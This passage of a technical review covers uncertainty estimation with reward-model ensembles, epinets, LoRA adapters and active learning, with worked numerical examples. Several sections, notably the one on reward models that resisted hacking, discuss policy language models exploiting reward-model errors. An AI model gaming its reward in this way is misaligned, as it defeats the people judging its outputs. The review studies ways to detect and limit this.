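Here μ(x) is BERT's ordinary prediction, φ(x) its last-layer features, and z a list of normally distributed random numbers. The function h is a small trainable network with 50 units per hidden layer. The function h_P is a random network that training never changes, and λ sets its strength.

The random part makes the predictions vary with z from the start. Under log loss, variation around a given average score raises the expected loss, so training pushes h to cancel the variation on examples it has seen. Suppose z is a single number with variance 1, and λh_P equals 2 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar input. On the familiar input, h might learn to output −1.9, which leaves 0.1z, with a variance of 0.01. On the unfamiliar one, it might output −0.5, which leaves 1.5z, with a variance of 2.25.

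This variance can fall towards zero as data accumulate, unlike the dropout variance in the linear example. The fixed random network comes from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. They proved that a version of this method that adds noise to the labels reproduces exact Bayesian regression for linear models with Gaussian noise.

### Active learning with BERT

Osband and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on eight language classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection. At each step, the algorithm drew 40 random examples and trained on the 4 whose predictions varied most with z. On average, it needed about half the labels to match a carefully tuned baseline trained on all the data.

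The improvement came from the choice of examples. The same epinet did much worse with random examples, falling short of the baseline on many tasks. Choosing examples by the entropy of a single prediction never reached the baseline on MNLI, a sentence-implication task. The researchers attribute this to noisy examples, which is also how Gleave and Irving explained the failure of uncertainty sampling.

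Like epinets, ensembles of output layers on one BERT model and dropout in the output layers saved many labels, though they needed more computation than epinets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing a pre-trained model ruins active learning, because all the members of these ensembles shared BERT.

The labels may explain part of the difference. BERT gets about 16% of MNLI examples wrong, and at that error rate, Mussmann and Liang's formula implies that random choice could need 1.6 to 3.1 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling, compared with at most about 1.3 times for the Reddit comparisons. The formula is only a rough guide here, since uncertainty sampling did poorly on MNLI, but it suggests that Osband and colleagues had more room for improvement.

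### Active learning with Gemini

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, fixed and trained ten reward-model heads on its last-layer features. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units, and a penalty kept it near its own random starting weights to preserve diversity among the heads. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses and the algorithm chose two. A simulated rater, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, then gave a preference between them.

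They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses to which a single reward model gives high rewards.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the heads' preference probabilities vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes the favourite response of each. If both have the same favourite, it redraws the second head, up to 30 times.

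Infomax closely resembles the maximum variance rule of the 2022 experiment. Suppose two heads give four responses these rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The heads disagree most about C and D. One predicts a 92% chance that C beats D, and the other predicts 2%. Infomax would therefore request a label for this pair, even though neither head ranks C or D first. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with B, and that label could change the final choice.

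Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling also clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates, so the disagreement between heads was informative. Performance levelled off at about ten heads, which is further reason to doubt that thousands of members would have made the 2022 ensemble work.

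The researchers also tested the uncertainty estimates directly, by scoring predictions of several votes at once. Suppose one model gives a summary a 50% chance of winning each vote, and another puts equal weight on that chance being 10% or 90%. Both give a single win a 50% chance, so they predict single votes equally well. But the first model gives two straight wins a 25% chance, while the second gives them (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 41%. The ten heads predicted single votes about as well as one reward model, but predicted several votes together much better.

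The larger supply of comparisons probably helps explain why this experiment succeeded where Gleave and Irving's failed. With 100 responses there are 4,950 possible pairs for each prompt, whereas Gleave and Irving's algorithm chose from 16 ready-made comparisons. The goal was also different. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how often the simulated rater preferred the best of 100 responses to an ordinary one, and double Thompson sampling concentrates on the responses that might be the best. Label noise alone cannot explain the different results, because the simulated rater gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time, which made its labels about as noisy as human judgements of summaries.

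Their simulation has a weakness similar to the 2022 oracle's. Gemini Nano and Gemini Pro belong to the same family, and the simulation would not count a mistake they share as an error.

### What the noise cannot reach

Shared pre-training still limits both experiments. The epinet and the Gemini heads add randomness after the pre-trained model has computed its features, so, like dropout before the last layer, they cannot reveal a difference that the features omit. These methods make better use of the disagreement that remains after pre-training.

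An uncertainty estimate that misses errors fine-tuning cannot fix may still be good enough for active learning, because more labels would not correct those errors. For example, if the features are frozen and lack the relevant information, another thousand labels on tax disputes would not help. Protection against reward hacking requires an estimate that also covers these errors, because a language model can exploit any error in the reward, whether or not more labels would fix it. The successes of 2022 and 2024 are therefore good evidence that ensembles with shared pre-training can help choose which examples to label, but weak evidence that disagreement between members can reveal errors they all inherited.

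Dwaracherla and colleagues expect that training the language model as well as the heads would improve performance. Randomness in every layer might then capture more of the model's uncertainty. But the random index would probably have to be present during pre-training to represent uncertainty about what the model learned from the pre-training text, and neither study measured how much compute that would take.

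A further objection is that none of these methods measures how far an input is from the training data. They measure how much the output changes when the noise changes, which can be small for very unfamiliar inputs. Take the linear layer again, with weights of 0.5 for length, 1 for overlap and 0 for legal vocabulary, a feature that no training example used and whose weight a penalty has shrunk to zero. At a dropout rate of 0.1:

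| Text | Features | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary summary | (2, 1, 0) | 0.22 |
| Short string of legal terms | (0.2, 0.1, 9) | 0.002 |

The variance for the strange text is about a hundredth of that for the ordinary summary. An epinet can fail in a similar way if the pre-trained model represents an unfamiliar text with familiar features. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that take distance into account because reinforcement learning can produce unfamiliar text.

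However, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show that even in a linear model, a measure of how rare an input is can be a poor guide to uncertainty about its reward, because the measure isn't adjusted to reflect which differences matter for the task. For example, a summary with odd formatting may be far from the training data but still easy to judge. The two tax summaries have nearly identical wording, so a distance measure could flag both as unfamiliar but could not show which one is false.

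## Adding diversity while fine-tuning one model

A developer who fine-tunes several ensemble members from one pre-trained model can make them more diverse by giving them different random heads or adapters, training them on different data, rewarding disagreement during training, or taking larger steps away from the pre-trained weights. All of these methods can increase disagreement, but they improve an uncertainty estimate only if the added disagreement is concentrated on inputs where the pooled prediction is wrong.

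### Heads held near their random starts

The cheapest version trains several small heads on a fixed language model. *RewardUQ* includes an ensemble of 20 such heads, which differ only in their random starting weights. Like Dwaracherla and colleagues, the researchers preserve some of this initial variety with a penalty on each head's loss:

(λ / d) × ‖θ − θ_start‖²,

where θ holds the head's d weights and λ sets the strength. Every head has its own start, so the penalty pulls each one towards a different place.

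A single weight w shows the effect. Let w* be the value that fits the data best, w₀ the random start, and h a measure of how strongly the data determine the weight. With squared loss, training minimises

½h(w − w*)² + ½λ(w − w₀)²,

which gives w = (hw* + λw₀) / (h + λ). If the starts have variance s², the trained weights have variance s² × (λ / (h + λ))². The table compares this with the exact Bayesian variance when λ, s² and the variance of the label noise are all 1:

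| Strength of the data, h | Variance between penalised heads | Exact Bayesian variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Training removes most of the heads' disagreement where there is plenty of data and none of it where there is no data. This pattern doesn't depend on when training stops, unlike the disagreement that remains after a short training run. But in the lower two rows the heads' disagreement understates the uncertainty, because they all fit the same noisy labels. Adding separate random noise to each head's labels, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer did, would add the missing variance.

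The researchers tried penalty weights of 0, 0.1 and 1 for each of ten starting models, and a positive weight worked best for eight of them. This is mild evidence that the penalty helps. However, the penalty can also reduce overfitting, so the extra disagreement may not be why it helped.

Heads can also differ in design. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained five heads on a frozen text encoder, with different adapter sizes, dropout rates and ways of summarising the encoder's output. The heads predict simple attributes of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and a classifier turns their average into a final label. The variance between heads is the epistemic estimate. On restaurant reviews, its rank correlation with whether the final label was wrong compares with two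 standard methods as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation between disagreement and error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.2% | 0.185 |
| Five independently trained models | 71.1% | 0.201 |
| Varied heads on frozen DistilBERT | 68.2% | 0.251 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.251 means that disagreement is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 66% of the time, compared with about 63% for the independently trained models. Disagreement among the varied heads was therefore slightly more informative, although the heads were slightly less accurate. All three signals were weak, and on emotion labels the correlation for the varied heads was only 0.089.

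Mukherjee and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty with a separate output, which they train to predict how much human annotators disagree. On the restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.742 with the rate at which annotators marked an attribute as unknown. Training on disagreement reduces the risk of counting the model's ignorance as randomness, but it requires several annotations per text. The output also uses the same frozen encoder as the epistemic estimate, so both estimates can be wrong when the encoder represents a text badly.

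### LoRA ensembles and their baselines

LoRA adapters change the inner layers as well as the output, using a small fraction of the resources needed to train every weight. Xi Wang, Laurence Aitchison and Maja Rudolph proposed ensembles of LoRA adapters for large language models in 2023. Mühlematter and colleagues developed a version for classifiers, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe its reported diversity and calibration as favourable.

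That seems to conflict with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that pairs of adapters kept only 9% to 18% of the spread between independently trained models. But they point out that Mühlematter and colleagues' baseline also consists of members fine-tuned from a shared backbone, so both results can be true. For example, suppose independently pre-trained models have a spread of 100, ordinary fine-tuned copies 10, and LoRA members 12. The LoRA ensemble is then 20% more diverse than the fine-tuned one but 88% less diverse than the independent one.

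The choice of baseline probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because full copies branched from the same checkpoint also disagreed more than twice as much as the adapters. The task may matter too. Both adapters in those pairs began with identical predictions, but on a new task each adapter can have its own random head, as in *RewardUQ*, so the members disagree from the start. Good calibration does not show that an ensemble ranks inputs well.

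### Four methods on the same reward models

*RewardUQ* compares the ensemble of heads and a LoRA ensemble with two other methods:

| Method | What varies | What stays shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 small heads | Each head's random start | Language model and training data |
| 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16 | Each adapter and its head | Original weights and training data |
| 20 dropout masks before the last layer | The mask | All trained weights |
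| Bayesian linear head | Nothing, since a formula gives the variance | Language model and training data |

The Bayesian head applies the idea in the last column of the earlier variance table to many weights. Its variance is large for features that the training comparisons rarely covered.

The researchers started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

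Each method assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define the interval from r − βu to r + βu for a fixed β. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. With β = 2, a reward of 2.0 with uncertainty 0.3 gives the interval 1.4 to 2.6, and a reward of 1.0 with uncertainty 0.1 gives 0.8 to 1.2. These intervals do not overlap, so the prediction that the first response is better counts as confident.

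Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of each that were confident. The ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

The score rises with confident right answers and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the features.

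This fits the earlier example of the two tax summaries. A head cannot use information that the features omit, but training on millions of comparisons may add it, so a better shared starting point can help more than a different way of measuring disagreement. But the members also share any mistakes the Skywork model learned.

Part of the effect may come from the score itself, because it mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Take three models tested on 100 comparisons:

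| Model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, always confident | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| B, selectively confident | 80 | 60 | 5 | 0.58 |
| C, always confident | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

Model C scores higher than model B because it is more accurate, even though only B has useful uncertainty estimates. But the researchers found that the Skywork models combined higher accuracy with a better balance of confident right and wrong answers, so accuracy is not the only reason for their lead. They also limited calibration error when they chose training settings, which makes a model like C less likely to score highest.

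Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In the largest ordinary Qwen3 model, the calibration error of the head ensemble's bounds also rose sharply. Each of the four methods builds on a single language model, and the comparison includes no ensemble of separately pre-trained models. It can therefore rank ways of using a shared pre-trained model, but not measure how much sharing one worsens the uncertainty estimates.

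### Different data for each member

Training each ensemble member on different data can reveal uncertainty that comes from having few examples. Suppose a model has to learn from 100 votes how often readers prefer terse summaries, and the votes split evenly. The estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If all members train on the same 100 votes, they give the same answer and the ensemble shows no uncertainty. If each member trains on its own random half of the votes, the root-mean-square difference between the members' estimates and the full estimate is about 0.05, which matches the standard error.

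Gleave and Irving's comparison weights of 0 and 2 do much the same thing, but they cannot reveal errors from pre-training.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, make a stronger case for splitting the data. They wanted to estimate the uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the disagreement of smaller, cheaper models. The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems:

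1. Add random low-rank noise to the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model to make three variants, and treat the disagreement between them as the true epistemic uncertainty.
2. Train six 3-billion-parameter students to imitate the large model's answers, and pool them in pairs into three groups.
3. Estimate the uncertainty as the disagreement between the students plus the KL divergence of their pooled prediction from a stand-in for the large model's average prediction.

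The students differed in their data, in random noise added to their starting weights, or in both:

| What differed between students | Typical error of the estimate | Rank correlation with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing trained (baseline) | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Starting noise | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Training data | 0.204 | 0.917 |
| Both | 0.314 | 0.918 |

The table shows that separate data greatly improved the size of the estimates but barely changed their order, and a user needs only the order to find the least reliable predictions. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Park and colleagues, who conclude that random initialisation alone fails to make the students diverse and that separate data prevents their disagreement from vanishing.

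The last row is also a problem for their explanation. The students in that row trained on separate data too, yet their estimates were almost as far off as those of the students with starting noise alone. The noise may have made the estimates worse, in which case much of the improvement in the third row came from leaving it out. In a further check on how to divide the data, every arrangement, including training on a single portion, had an error between 0.202 and 0.215, so the division seems to have mattered little.

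On the practical task of detecting wrong answers, a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 78.4% of the time with the trained students, and 78.5% of the time with students that had no such training. The target also comes from random noise around one model, which, like dropout, cannot show how a separately pre-trained model would have answered. An ensemble could therefore reproduce the target perfectly and still miss every error from pre-training.

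### Rewarding disagreement

A more direct approach is to include disagreement in the training objective. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this on their small byte-level models. They took a parent model and a branch that had shared 62.5% of its training, and changed only the branch's loss:

branch loss − 2λ × spread between parent and branch.

The spread of a pair is ½(L_parent + L_branch) − L_pool. With λ = 1, the objective becomes 2L_pool − L_parent. The branch cannot change the parent's loss, so it is trained only to improve the pooled prediction. This is the most favourable setting for the idea, because the objective does not reward disagreement that makes the pooled prediction worse on the training text.

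For models with 2.8 million parameters, the results in bits per byte on held-out text were:

| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Loss of the pooled prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

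The best setting, λ = 0.5, closed only about 4% of the gap between the late branch and the independent pair. Across four model sizes, λ = 1 multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but higher member losses offset 93% to 106% of the increase. When the researchers averaged the members' probabilities instead of pooling them geometrically, the pooled loss rose at every size.

The penalty hardly changes the invisible loss, even though it improves the earlier measure of visible uncertainty. With the same estimate of the irreducible loss as before, the visible share rises from about 1.6% to 4.2%. It rises because the members get worse in different ways, which makes more error visible without revealing much of the error they already shared.

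Such disagreement can be useless. Suppose two members both predict 50% for two pairs of summaries. Readers split evenly on the first pair, but on the second, the tax post, 95% of them prefer the accurate summary. If the members move to 30% and 70% on both pairs, the spread rises by 0.13 bits on each, but the pooled prediction stays at 50%. Its error is still zero on the first pair and 0.71 bits on the second, so the added disagreement does not distinguish the good prediction from the bad one.

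Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured average losses but did not test whether the penalty changed the ranking of inputs. Extra disagreement on the worst predictions could still be useful, even if the pooled loss stayed the same. As with late branching, the results may not carry over to an ensemble fine-tuned on a new task.

### Wider exploration of the basin

Sadrtdinov and colleagues used image classifiers to look more closely at how far members can move before extra diversity stops helping. They tested snapshot ensembles, which take their members from one long training run. After fine-tuning the first member, the developer raises the learning rate so that the weights move away, lowers it so that they settle, and saves the result as the next member. Larger learning rates and longer cycles move the weights further.

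In the ordinary version, each member starts from the previous one, so later members drift further from the pre-trained model. To limit this drift, StarSSE starts every later member from the first fine-tuned one. All members share their pre-training and the first fine-tuning run, and differ in the training that follows.

The table gives results for ensembles of five models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Disagreement is the share of images on which two members give different labels, divided by the error rate of the worse member and multiplied by 100.

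| Ensemble | Disagreement | Average member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarSSE, small steps | 39 | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned | 66 | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| StarSSE, best setting | 72 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Snapshots that left the basin | 81 | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Separately pre-trained | 80 | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Moderate exploration increased disagreement with almost no loss in the members' accuracy. The snapshots that left the basin disagreed about as much as separately pre-trained networks, but their ensemble was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than an ensemble of those networks, and also less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned ensemble. Its members had overfitted the new task and lost much of the benefit of pre-training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues largely fixed this with a penalty that kept later members close to the first fine-tuned one, which raised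 the ensemble's accuracy from 85.6% to 87.3%.

On this task, StarSSE closed 39% of the accuracy gap between fine-tuned and separately pre-trained ensembles. With a different kind of pre-training, it closed 56%. On a collection of scenes, it closed 47% or 81%, depending on the pre-training. But it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on damaged images, such as photographs with added noise. Ensemble members that overfit slightly can perform equally well on familiar images and worse only on unfamiliar ones, where uncertainty estimates matter most.

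On chest X-rays, however, separate pre-training raised disagreement only from 42 to 44, and the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well. StarSSE had higher disagreement, at 46, and was more accurate than both. When the new task is very different from the pre-training task, separate pre-training may add little variety, and varying the fine-tuning may be more worthwhile. These experiments measured accuracy, so we don't know how well the disagreement predicted errors.

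### Reward models that resisted hacking

The strongest evidence in favour of fine-tuned ensembles comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They studied reward hacking with a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced, in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges:

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters writes two responses to each of about 46,000 prompts.
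2. The gold model, which has 7 billion parameters, scores both, and the scores determine which response the label favours. In some runs, the researchers then flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Five smaller reward models train on all these labels. They start from the same pre-trained model and differ only in the random start of the head and the order of the data.
4. The language model optimises the ensemble's reward, and the gold model scores the results.

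The main reward models had 44 million parameters. Coste and colleagues combined the five rewards by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Only the last two methods discount responses on which the models disagree.

For best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. The two cautious rules showed no reward hacking in either case, but the plain mean did with flipped labels.

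In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Combined with a small penalty of 0.01 on drifting from the original language model, they prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final responses clearly worse.

The share of prompts on which an ensemble beat single reward models, with flipped labels, helps to separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of using disagreement:

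| Size of the reward models | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, minus variance | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, minus variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that most of the gain in best-of-n selection came from averaging, and that a discount for disagreement added little. In reinforcement learning, the discount added 7 to 8 percentage points, so the disagreement carried useful information. The success of the lowest-reward rule supports this, because it can reject a bad response only if at least one member gives that response a low score. Members with the same pre-training must therefore have differed on many of the responses that could fool one of them.

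With flipped labels, the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model optimised the plain mean, but it rose by only about 20% with the variance discount. Optimising the plain mean had moved the language model towards responses on which the members disagreed, and the discount largely prevented this.

### Label noise and synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues' results are more favourable than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found hacks that survived even in pre-train ensembles. Label noise is one possible explanation. The gain from using an ensemble was 75% with flipped labels and 30% without, so the noise increased the benefit but did not create it. The members also disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, probably because each fitted the wrong labels somewhat differently.

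Noise also can't easily explain the contrast between the two studies, because human preference labels are noisy too. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement between human annotators. The kind of noise may matter more than the amount. Random flips at this rate turn a certain preference into a 75% preference without reversing it. With enough data these flips average out, but a consistent human preference for longer summaries remains, and every ensemble member can learn it.

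Synthetic labels could matter for the same reason. The gold model's scores determine what counts as a good response, so if it slightly overrates lists, a language model that learns to write more lists appears to have improved. Eisenstein and colleagues found their hacks by examining how the texts had changed, which can reveal a habit that every reward model scores highly. The gold model did catch some real failures. It gave low scores to the very long and repetitive answers that reinforcement learning against single reward models produced.

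The strength of the optimisation is a less likely explanation, because Coste and colleagues got the more favourable result under stronger optimisation, at least for best-of-n selection. A standard measure of how far best-of-n selection moves the output is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 for their 12,500 responses and 3.2 for the 64 summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' test.

Coste and colleagues varied the amount of label noise, the size of the reward models and the amount of data, but every experiment used labels from the gold model, so the effect of synthetic labels remains untested. To test it, researchers could train the same reward models on the same responses, once with gold labels and once with human labels, and have people judge the final outputs in both cases. Adding a pre-train ensemble to each condition would also show how much protection is lost when ensemble members share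 one pre-trained model.
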